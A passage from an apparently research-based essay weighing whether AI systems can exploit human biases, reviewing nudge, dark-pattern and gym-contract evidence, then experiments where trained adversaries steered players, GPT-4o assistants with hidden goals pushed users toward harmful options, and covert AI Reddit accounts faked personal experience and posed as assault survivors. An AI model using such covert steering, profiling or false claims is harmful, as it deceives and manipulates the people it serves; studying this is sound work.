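| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

Each trade seems to him at least as good as refusing, but the lone trader leaves him with less food for each day. When traders compete, they have to offer better terms, and he ends up where he started. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version of this result. In their model of a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that simply reduces what they own, however wrong their beliefs about their own future behaviour. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading has a cost, such losses are plausible only if people misjudge what they will do later.

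The Nobel-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue almost the opposite in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They compare a market to supermarket checkout queues, which stay about equally long because each new shopper joins the shortest. Entrepreneurs look for profits in the same way, so if people have a weakness that someone could profit from, sooner or later someone will. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells very sweet, high-calorie cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping centres, where people who had no plan to eat one can smell them. Sellers don't have to be wicked for this to happen, because a seller who declines to use a profitable trick loses business to one who uses it.

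The two accounts of competition conflict less than they seem to. In Laibson's food example, the man understands each offer and is wrong only about himself, so a rival can win his business with a better price. Competition gives no such help to a customer who misunderstands the offer. A bank model by Laibson and Xavier Gabaix shows why, and invented numbers can illustrate it.

Running an account costs a bank $100 a year. The bank charges extra fees that half of its customers don't foresee, and each of those customers pays $60 in fees. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $70, at which the bank just covers its costs. Customers who don't foresee the fees therefore pay $130. The others avoid the fees by going to $10 worth of trouble, so they pay the equivalent of $80. An honest rival now offers an account for $100 with no fees and explains the old bank's fees to everyone. Customers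 who learn about the fees do better to stay with the old bank and avoid them, so the honest bank gains nothing by teaching them.

No bank in this model makes an excess profit, but half of the customers pay $30 more than their accounts cost. Most of that money goes to the better-informed customers. Low profits in an industry are therefore weak evidence that nobody in it is being exploited. Laibson gives the real example of a printer that sold for $29.99 and would have used about $2,400 worth of ink over four years. In a survey he cites, only 3% of buyers said they had known the cost of ink per page when they bought their printer.

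Akerlof and Shiller give a good reason to expect sellers to find profitable tricks, but they don't show how many tricks are profitable. A trick has to earn more than it costs in development, lost customers and legal trouble. Their argument is also hard to test, because one can always say that a weakness nobody exploits wasn't profitable to exploit.

### A judge who makes no mistakes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can steer even someone who reasons perfectly. In its example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants correct verdicts and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to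 call, but must report the results honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can double the conviction rate to 60% by choosing a less accurate test.

Take 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. The prosecutor picks a test that is positive for all 30 guilty defendants. The judge will convict those who test positive as long as at least half of them are guilty, so the test can also be positive for 30 innocent people. If x is the chance that an innocent defendant tests positive, Bayes' rule gives the same limit:

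0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) ≥ 0.5, so x ≤ 3/7

The judge then convicts 60 people out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

The prosecutor can't do any better. A rational judge's estimates of guilt, averaged over all defendants, must equal the true figure of 30%. She is at least 50% sure whenever she convicts, so she can convict at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of defendants. If she were more cautious and convicted only when at least 90% sure, he could get at most 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, slightly more than the 30% he would get if she knew who was guilty.

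Her reasoning also keeps the prosecutor from making her verdicts less accurate. If she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence, 70 of 100 verdicts would have been correct. With the prosecutor's test, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70. He has stopped her from learning more, but her verdicts are as accurate as they would have been without him. The woman with the paintings, by contrast, would have been better off if she had never met the dealer. The prosecutor's success does harm the 30 innocent defendants who go to prison.

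This protection depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor designed the test. If she wrongly believed the test was always accurate, he could use one that came back positive for everyone, and she would convict all 100 defendants when only 30 were guilty. The laptop buyer in the first section who mistakes a one-sided list for an impartial one is in the same position. Linch counts selectively gathering true evidence as one of the forms AI persuasion can take.

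The prosecutor also needs to know a great deal about the judge. If he designs his test for a 30% rate of guilt when both the true rate and the judge's estimate are 20%, a positive result makes her only about 37% sure of guilt, and she convicts nobody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. With this judge, the rate of guilt could then be anywhere from 20% to almost 70%. To be sure of persuading her, he must plan for 20%, so his test can be positive for at most a quarter of innocent people. If the true rate is 30%, he gets 47.5% of defendants convicted instead of 60%.

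Real conversations are much less tidy than the Bayesian persuasion model. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post about applying the model to persuasive AI, the economist Karthik Tadepalli expects that listing all the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. The model is more useful for proving that careful reasoners can still be influenced than for estimating how much.

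### When people switch strategies

People don't have to go on using a rule that has stopped working. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, propose that people learn which strategy to use from what each has earned them. In the model, every strategy has a score, and the chance that a person uses it is its share of the total:

chance of using strategy i = score of i / sum of all scores

After each decision, the person adds the payoff to the score of the strategy they used. In all four of Rieskamp and Otto's experiments, once people had received enough feedback, the best-performing strategy also best predicted their choices.

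Other work supports the idea that people fit their strategies to what works. Bröder and Newell compared 11 experimental conditions in which people played a stock market game that was new to them. Use of take-the-best, a rule that decides on one good reason, rose with its payoff relative to weighing all the evidence (correlation 0.83). Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) report in *The recognition heuristic* that people also follow recognition more often where its validity is higher.

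People are slow to change a strategy that has worked. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer had people make 80 decisions in a market that favoured one strategy and then, in some groups, 80 more in a market that favoured another. Rieskamp (2008) reanalysed the results in *The importance of learning when making inferences*. Of the people who started in the market that favoured take-the-best, only 27% were using the better strategy after the change. Among those who started in the other market, the figure was 65%, although Bröder and Schiffer's own analysis, which allowed for more strategies, found no such switch. Telling people that the market had changed helped only a little.

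The scores in the model explain the delay. Suppose a shopper's score is 90 for buying brands she recognises and 10 for reading reviews, so she reads reviews one time in ten. Recognition then stops working and gains no more points, while reading reviews gains 1 point each time. Because she seldom reads reviews, she is slow to learn that they work better, and it takes about 280 purchases on average before she is as likely to read reviews as to rely on recognition. If every bad purchase also takes a point off the score for recognition, this takes about 80 purchases.

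An opponent can stay ahead of this learning by learning faster. A seller who tries a new sales page on thousands of visitors a day learns far more quickly than a customer who buys one phone every three years. Hiding the loss also works, because a customer who never notices a fee can't learn from it. A later section covers AI systems trained to find exploitable patterns in people's choices.

The opponent may not need speed or secrecy. Suppose a shopping assistant finds the best product for a customer 95% of the time, and the customer alone would manage 80%. The operator could have the assistant recommend an inferior sponsored product in almost one case in six, and the customer would still do better with it than without it. Even a customer who learned perfectly from experience would keep following its advice. If the assistant were more accurate, the operator could mislead the customer more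 often, in almost one case in five at 99% accuracy. The harm could be greater than these rates suggest if the operator saved the bad recommendations for expensive purchases.

### What follows if a bias is adaptive

If a bias comes from an adaptive rule, getting rid of the rule also removes its benefits. The charger shopper was right 80% of the time before the bad brands advertised and 48% afterwards. If she guessed instead, she would be right 50% of the time in both markets. Recognition would therefore serve her better than guessing even if bad brands advertised in nine markets out of ten. If she could instead read reviews that were right 70% of the time, she should switch once bad brands advertised in more than about three markets in ten. Giving her sound advice requires knowing how common such markets are, which can't be learned from the psychology of recognition.

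She may still be exploited. The rule has worked well in markets that nobody had rigged against it, and because of that record she keeps using it when someone rigs one. A foolish belief, on the other hand, doesn't necessarily put people at risk, as the buyer of life-saving apples shows. We can therefore infer little about whether others can exploit a bias from whether it is a defect of the mind.

What Premise 3 describes is possible, but only under conditions that it doesn't mention. The exploiter has to control some of what the person sees and know enough about how the person chooses. The person also has to lack either a rival offer they can understand or feedback that would teach them to change. These conditions are more common in some trades than in others. Someone buying apples at a market stall can compare several sellers and taste the fruit the same day, while someone who takes out a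 pension may wait 30 years to learn what the fees cost.

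## How far known biases move people outside the laboratory

Governments, shops and advertisers used research on biases long before chatbots existed. On its simplest reading, premise 3 says that anyone who knows about a bias can use it to move people. If so, these efforts should have had large and reliable effects. Researchers have the most data on nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear.

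### The dispute over nudges

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations after correcting an error in the data. If that is right, the average person who is nudged does more of the desired behaviour than about two-thirds of people who aren't.

They also noticed that small trials reported larger effects than big ones, which suggests that small trials with disappointing results went unpublished. In the first version of the article, where the average effect was 0.45, they estimated that the true effect would be 0.31 if this selection was moderate and 0.03 if it was severe. They found only partial support for severe selection and kept their conclusion that nudges work.

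Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, argued that the selection was severe. They combined several statistical models of how results go unreported, giving most weight to those that fitted the data best, and the average effect fell to 0.04. It fell to zero for nudges that only provide information and was 0.12 for nudges that change the structure of a choice, with a plausible range of zero to 0.43 for the latter.

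The title of their letter is easy to misread. Across all nudges, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a positive one, so they gave little evidence for either. Almost every category also showed signs that some nudges work better than others.

*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the replication blog Replication Index, objects to the correction's assumption that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire. Because 91% of the effects in the data are positive, it also implies that researchers left most of those failures unpublished. But the data would look much the same if few nudges backfired, most did very little and some did a lot. A method that drops the assumption and uses only the positive results puts their average effect at 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14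 to 0.60).

Replication Index adds that even in the sceptics' models, the nudges that work have a respectable average effect of 0.26 or 0.44. But even a bell curve centred on zero has a positive half, and the average of that half depends on how spread out the curve is. The figures therefore mean that the effects of nudges vary a great deal, which helps a seller only if the seller can find out which nudges work.

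### How selective publication inflates an average

The best evidence on selective publication comes from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which obtained the results of every trial, published or not, run by two large American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to government services. A typical nudge was a reworded letter or an email reminder. In the 126 trials analysed, which covered 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In a sample of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

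An earlier version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), reports that the median academic nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, enough to reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. The median nudge from the government units had 10,006 people, enough to detect effects of 0.8 points.

Suppose that every nudge raises take-up by 1.4 points. In a trial as small as the typical academic one, the measured effect would have a standard error of about 2.25 points and would be statistically significant only above 4.4 points. About one trial in eleven would exceed that threshold by chance. If journals published only those trials, the average published effect would be about 5.5 points, four times the true effect, even if every researcher measured honestly. In trials as large as the nudge units', the threshold would be about 0.6 points, and nearly every trial would exceed it.

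Real journals are less strict than this, but DellaVigna and Linos estimated in 2020 that only about one in ten academic trials without a significant result was published. In the final article, they attribute about 70% of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 points to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves; for example, academics more often dealt with people face to face.

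Larger reviews have found the same pattern. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training. Correcting for selection reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063.

People who know this literature may therefore overestimate how easily biases move behaviour. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' average result, the median guess was 4 percentage points, while people who ran nudges professionally guessed 1.95.

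An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worth having, because rewording a letter costs almost nothing extra. If a government sent the reworded letter to a million people, about 14,000 would act differently. This fits the weak version of the exploitability argument, in which small advantages add up over many people, much better than the strong version.

### Why defaults are an exception

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of the nudge units' average because they wanted to compare similar nudges and only one of the units' trials changed a default. They add that government units seldom have the power to change defaults.

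Defaults usually work better than other nudges. Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of defaults at 0.62 before correcting for selection, and *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts it at 0.58, although its margin of error runs from 0.17 to 1.00. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries and found that the share of people registered as organ donors was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law presumed consent than where people had to sign up.

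A default takes effect without any action, whereas a reminder letter works only if the recipient opens it, reads it and then does something. The default therefore includes people who are busy, forgetful or indifferent, as well as those who agree with it. The organ donation figure is so large partly because presumed consent counts people who have never thought about the question. The figure also comes from comparing countries that differ in other ways, so the default may not explain the whole gap.

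Inertia has limits, too. According to a review article, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, whether a nudge works depends on whether people already wanted the option, but not on whether they know about the nudge or decide quickly or carefully. If that is right, a seller should find it easier to nudge a customer into a pension she had meant to start than into a magazine subscription she would never have considered.

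Nudge trials are also an imperfect test of premise 3, because the people who run them are mostly trying to help, and by honest means. A company willing to hide a price or a cancel button has more ways to influence people.

### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface designed to get users to do what they would not otherwise choose. To measure how well dark patterns work, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*) gave people an online survey about privacy that ended with an offer of a paid identity theft protection plan. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and told them the truth afterwards.

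The control version simply let people accept or decline. The mild version labelled acceptance as "recommended" and put refusal behind a button for other options. The aggressive version also made people who kept refusing sit through several pages of information. Strahilevitz (2022) gives the results in slides for California's privacy regulator:

| Design | Signed up | Signed up, counting drop-outs as refusals |
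|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

These effects are far larger than those of the nudge units, but the aggressive design also put people off. The difference between the two columns implies that roughly one person in eight abandoned the aggressive version, whereas few abandoned the mild one. The researchers also asked people about their mood and how free they had felt to refuse, and found a strong backlash against the aggressive design but not against the mild one. A company that depends on repeat business might therefore prefer the mild design, which still more than doubled sign-ups.

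In a second experiment comparing individual techniques, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. These hardly depend on cognitive biases, although Luguri and Strahilevitz write that dark patterns typically exploit them. Hiding a price would mislead even a perfect reasoner, and someone who values her time may sensibly give in to an interface that keeps wasting it. Messages urging people to act now are closer to what people usually mean by exploiting a bias, and they didn't increase sign-ups.

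Since nobody paid for the plan, the experiment can't tell us how many people would have cancelled once they saw the first bill.

### Paying for a gym and not going

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for up to four years. At two of the clubs, anyone could buy ten visits for $100. The usual alternative was a monthly contract for $70 to $85 that renewed automatically until the member cancelled.

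Members who paid for this contract without help from an employer went about 4.3 times a month in their first six months, so they paid more than $17 a visit. Four in five would have paid less for the same visits with ten-visit passes. Those who joined early enough for the researchers to follow most memberships to the end lost an average of $614 out of $1,423 spent.

The members seem to have calculated correctly but overestimated how often they would go. In a separate survey at a Californian shopping centre, gym users expected to go 9.5 times the next month, which would have made the monthly contract the right choice, but actual attendance at the New England clubs averaged 4.17. The survey had only 48 respondents and didn't track their attendance.

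Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187, although cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the club. One member in five let at least four months pass.

Some people may choose a flat fee to push themselves to exercise. That could explain why they signed the contract, but not why they kept paying after they stopped going to the gym. Pressure from sales staff is harder to rule out, and DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that it could explain most of their findings.

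Members on an annual contract, which ended unless they renewed it, lost nothing on average. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the annual contract was cheaper per month and attracted people who went slightly more often. Automatic renewal also had only a modest effect on how many people stayed. After about 14 months, roughly 40% of those who started on an annual contract were still members, and the share was 5 to 7 percentage points higher among those who started on a monthly one.

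Competition didn't protect these members. Ownership of American health clubs was unusually fragmented, yet 87 of the 97 clubs in the Boston area offered a contract that renewed every month. In the food example from the last section, a man who is wrong about his own future does better when a rival offers him a better price. The gym members' own club already listed a better price, but they thought it was worse because they expected to go often.

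### Matching advertisements to personality

Unlike the gyms, which offered everyone the same contracts, psychological targeting fits the message to the person. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and colleagues described Facebook campaigns that inferred how extraverted or open to experience people were from the pages they had "liked". The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that advertisements matched to personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

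Those percentages are relative to a small number. If one viewer in 1,000 would have bought the product anyway, a 50% increase from the better match adds one buyer for every 2,000 viewers.

One campaign advertised a puzzle game to introverts. An advertisement that suggested winding down after a hard day got 1.3 times as many clicks and 1.2 times as many purchases as the company's usual one, which promised intense action. But the calmer advertisement could have worked better on everybody, so the result doesn't show that matching it to introverts made the difference.

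Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic problem in 2018. Facebook's software selects which members of the target audience see each advertisement, and it favours those it predicts will respond. The two advertisements may therefore have reached different kinds of people.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the introverts click on 2% of all advertisements and the other half on 1%, whatever the advertisement says. If frequent clickers make up 70% of the audience for the calm advertisement and 30% of the audience for the other, the click rates will be 1.7% and 1.3%. The calm advertisement will seem 1.3 times as effective, although the wording had no effect.

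Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. Neither side could settle the question without knowing which users saw each advertisement. Later researchers have faced the same problem, according to *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), because platforms still use an advertisement's content to choose who sees it. The campaigns are therefore weak evidence that knowing someone's personality makes them easier to persuade.

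### Knowledge and control

In these cases, the exploiter's control over the choice seems to matter more than the exploiter's knowledge, which is the subject of Premise 3. The gyms knew nothing about any member's psychology, and the dark patterns were the same for everyone. Both had large effects because the seller decided what would happen if the customer did nothing, or how hard it was to refuse. Matz and colleagues knew more about each person but controlled only an advertisement, which people could scroll past.

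People are easiest to control when they are inattentive, and they are least attentive when little seems to be at stake. Someone who wouldn't throw away $187 may still put off sending a cancellation letter when the delay costs about $80 a month. A seller can therefore take a large sum from an inattentive customer in small amounts. People are harder to control when they care about a decision and already have a view, as field trials of political campaigning also suggest.

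Feedback protects people less than the last section might suggest. Gym members on the monthly contract could see from each charge exactly what they were paying, and they knew whether they had gone. But nothing prompted them to decide again whether to stay, as the end of an annual contract would have.

An AI system's power to exploit people may therefore depend heavily on what it is allowed to do. A chatbot that only recommends a gym is much like an advertiser, because the customer still has to act on the recommendation. If the chatbot also signs her up, renews her contract and handles requests to cancel, its operator controls the default, which is what happens to her membership if she does nothing.

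## Tests of AI systems aimed at human biases

Premise 4 of the exploitability argument is that an AI system optimized for influence will do better than human persuaders. The most direct test is to give a machine a goal that the participants don't share, let it use information about how they choose, and measure how much it influences them. Researchers have tried this in simple games, where the machine controls rewards, and in conversation, where it controls only its words.

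### Training a machine against a simulated player

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first trained a neural network on records of people playing a game under normal conditions, until it could predict a player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then froze this network and used it as a simulated player to train a second system, the adversary, because the training takes far more rounds than anyone could run with volunteers. The adversary scored whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted, and it learned by trial and error which rewards to offer and when. Finally, they tried the adversary on real people.

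In the main game, a player picks one of two squares 100 times. After each pick, the player sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, but never sees what the other square would have paid. The adversary decides before each pick whether each square will pay. It must put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so neither square is better overall.

Dezfouli and colleagues chose one square as the target. The adversary, which had learned from the records of 484 earlier players, then faced 157 new players. These new players picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two equally good squares.

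The adversary achieved this by controlling which rewards people found. It rewarded choices of the target early, until the player had settled on it, and then just often enough to keep the player there. It placed the other square's rewards at moments when the player was unlikely to pick that square. For example, if it placed 25 rewards there when the network estimated a 10% chance of the player picking that square, the player would find two or three of them.

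Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square. The adversary placed a reward on the other square right after each such try, when these players were likely to be back on the target. Nobody had programmed this trick or told the system about any named bias. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the network had learned something like a general form of the traditional biases, but they leave the connection to future research.

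The adversary worked better on the kind of player it had trained against. Another version was trained against Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. It steered Q-learning to the target choice about 73% of the time, but the simulated human only 58% of the time. The version trained against the simulated human steered Q-learning to the target 55% of the time, the simulated human 76% of the time, and real people 70% of the time.

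### Lapses of attention and misplaced trust

The second game tested people's ability to stop themselves from acting. Players saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press a key for each one except the 10% that were "no-go" shapes. This adversary had much less power, because it could only choose the order of the shapes and received no information about how each player was doing. It put more of the no-go shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip, but spread them out enough that players didn't become alert. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, which is a reliable difference but only about two extra errors in 350 shapes.

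In the third game, which involved trust, people played an investor and the adversary played a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to send back. If the investor sent 10 units, the trustee got 30, and returning 10 left both with 20.

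Dezfouli and colleagues trained one AI trustee to earn as much as it could. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing more, and repaid nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid random amounts. The researchers used the same method to train another trustee to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap.

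The first trustee's strategy works roughly like a confidence trick. No human swindler took part in the experiment, so we can't tell from it whether the machine was better at this than a person would have been.

### Engineers against psychologists

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the two-square game in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* and used it to set up a contest between two ways of influencing people. A "choice architect" relies on psychological principles, such as the idea that first impressions last, while a "choice engineer" uses a mathematical model to calculate which reward schedule should work best. Researchers could submit a fixed reward schedule for the static track, or a program that reacted to each player's choices for the dynamic track.

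Dan and Loewenstein's simulations suggested that engineering can influence choices more than a simple schedule does, but only with a good model of the player. Their simulated player followed Q-learning. A common-sense schedule, with the target's rewards at the start and the other option's rewards at the end, led the player to choose the target 55% of the time. A schedule calculated from the correct model raised this to 64%, and a program that reacted to each choice raised it to 70%. When the engineer used the wrong model, the calculated schedule got 53% and the reactive program 52%, both below the common-sense schedule.

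The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Technion UK (2025) announced that mathematical models can be more effective than psychological intuition.

However, the most successful entry in either track came from the intuition that people like regularity. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the program in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It rewarded every second pick of the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth. If players tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time.

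Dan and colleagues' conclusion is easier to reconcile with this result if it is about the schedules fixed in advance. Even among those, the engineers' lead was small. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the designers' own account, their intuitive static schedule got about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner of that track. They got the idea for the program while testing schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic.

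This matters for premise 4 because a hand-written rule did as well as the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained with neural networks. The two figures, 69.8% and 70%, come from separate groups of people, but the game, the limit on rewards and the recruitment website were the same. Machine learning saved the researchers from devising a trick themselves, but the trick it found wasn't noticeably stronger than the hand-written one.

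People whom the regular pattern steered also lost less than the 70% figure might suggest, winning about 25 rewards on average, the same as someone choosing at random. A player can guarantee 25 rewards by picking the same option every time. No strategy guarantees more, because a program could put both options' rewards on the same 25 turns. The game-theoretic measure of exploitability compares a player's winnings with that guaranteed amount, so by this measure the people who were steered lost nothing on average.

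Players missed some rewards they could have found. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options won about 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest. But each reward was worth only one cent, so players had little reason to search harder.

### Finding out who is being steered

George, Iyer and colleagues analysed how adversaries change people's choices in two such games, one with two options and one with no-go signals, in *Attractor Inversion* (2026). They fitted very small neural networks to people's choices and looked for each network's fixed points. A fixed point is the preference the network would settle on if the same event, such as picking an option and getting nothing, kept happening.

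After no reward, the fixed point was −0.24 under normal conditions and +1.11 under an adversary. If these are log-odds of picking the option again, they correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 75%. Players who would normally tend to leave an option that stopped giving rewards would tend to stay with it under an adversary. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes the player's whole pattern of response, not just individual choices.

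They propose testing for hidden steering by fitting a small network to the records of an app's users and looking for fixed points outside the normal range. They also report that a person's fixed point before any manipulation predicted susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, and that the 36% of people who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. Such a correlation needs checking on new people before anyone relies on it. If researchers measure susceptibility as the change from a starting score, random error in that score will produce a negative correlation even without a real relationship.

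### A hidden goal, with and without a list of tactics

A machine can't hand out rewards in conversation, but it can use many more tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested whether telling it about those tactics helps in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). They gave 233 people three problems each, about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

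Each problem had four options. One was best for the imaginary user described to participants, and the researchers had designed the other three to be harmful. In the fitness tracker problem, for example, one harmful option resembled an online scam, another exceeded the user's budget, and the third looked cheap but required a subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

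One assistant tried to help the participant. A second had a hidden goal. It would score 100 points if the participant came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best one. A third had the same hidden goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt and urgency. The table shows how often people switched.

| | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
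|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the article's results section. Its abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the hidden goal. Either way, the hidden goal had a large effect, and the list of tactics did not increase it.

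The list of tactics was associated with larger changes in how people rated the options when the topic was a purchase, but smaller changes when it was an emotional problem. Each combination of topic and assistant had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

Sabour and colleagues gave every assistant the participant's scores on a short personality test. They also told both manipulative assistants, including the hidden-goal one, to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and any vulnerabilities that came with their personality. The comparison therefore shows that a language model can manipulate people without being given manipulation tactics, but not that a hidden goal works without any attempt to use people's weaknesses.

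The assistant with the list mostly used its gentler tactics. In the emotional problems, 45.8% of its replies tried to make an option feel pleasant, while 5.1% used guilt and 0.3% used urgency. In the purchases, 23.1% of its replies diverted attention from awkward facts, but only 3.9% contained invented information.

The list of tactics may even have made the assistant's ulterior motive easier to notice. Nobody asked participants whether they suspected one, but some mentioned it in their comments on the purchases. About five people (13.2%) did so in the group whose assistant had only a hidden goal, compared with about eleven (28.9%) in the group whose assistant also had the tactics. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful.

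The participants had nothing at stake. They were choosing unbranded, imaginary products for an imaginary user and couldn't look anything up. Someone spending her own money might ask more questions or search for reviews. The emotional problems also depend on the researchers' view of what is good for people. For example, the researchers counted venting to others as harmful because research links it with worse mental health when no reflection follows. A participant who came to prefer venting may have disagreed with them about what the imaginary user needed.

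Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues ran a study with 369 judges for *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They found that aiming an AI debater's arguments at human biases shifted verdicts towards its side by 8.6 percentage points overall, although no single bias had a statistically significant effect.

### Covert agents on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. Their system generated 16 replies to each post, used a language model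 to compare them, and published the one rated best.

A moderator told Retraction Watch that the Reddit accounts had also posed as a black man and as a survivor of sexual assault (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers had already finished the experiment when they informed the moderators on 17 March 2025, although some accounts give the impression that public anger halted it. The moderators, who told the forum's users on 26 April, objected that the researchers had concealed the use of AI, impersonated vulnerable people and profiled users without their consent, and they filed a complaint with the university.

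The reaction stopped the researchers from using the results. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that Reddit also took legal steps. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The researchers apologized, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they promised not to publish their results or use the data again.

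However, Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed examined 1,532 of them. They used a language model to label the biases in each comment and had two people check a sample of 400 labels. The table shows the share of comments that contained each kind of biased reasoning.

| Kind of reasoning | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Availability: treating a vivid case as evidence that something is common | 43.8% |
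| Representativeness: judging likelihood by fit with a stereotype or story | 40.5% |
| Attribute substitution: answering an easier question than the one at issue | 40.4% |
| Illusion of validity: unwarranted certainty | 27.2% |
| Confirmation bias: dismissing evidence against one's view | 24.4% |
| Law of small numbers: generalizing from a few cases | 20.4% |
| Affect: letting feeling replace analysis | 19.8% |
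| Base-rate neglect: ignoring known proportions | 1.4% |

In one comment, the writer claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts. Jaidka and Ahmed labelled this as availability and representativeness, among other biases. People often argue like this, and the audit has no figures for how often the forum's human members do, so we can't tell whether the machines relied on biases more than their human opponents did.

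The audit also did not test whether such reasoning changed anyone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people, distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative cues from what people do afterwards. Frequent cues can be ineffective, as Sabour and colleagues' list of tactics suggests. The language models may also have argued from anecdotes simply because they had learned from people who do.

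The AI comments differed most clearly from human ones in their claims to authority. Earlier studies had found that most human replies on the forum contained none. The AI comments cited outside sources in 74.8% of cases and personal experience in 64.7%. The claims of personal experience were false, since a language model has had no such experiences. They exploited the sensible rule of believing what people say about their own lives, which usually works because most people who say they were trauma counsellors really were.

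### From two squares to a conversation

The games were easy to learn because little could happen in them. Before each pick, the adversary had four possible moves: reward both squares, neither, or either one alone. It got feedback on each move within seconds, and it controlled everything the player learned about the squares. The players had no reason to prefer either square and could not ask anyone else which was better.

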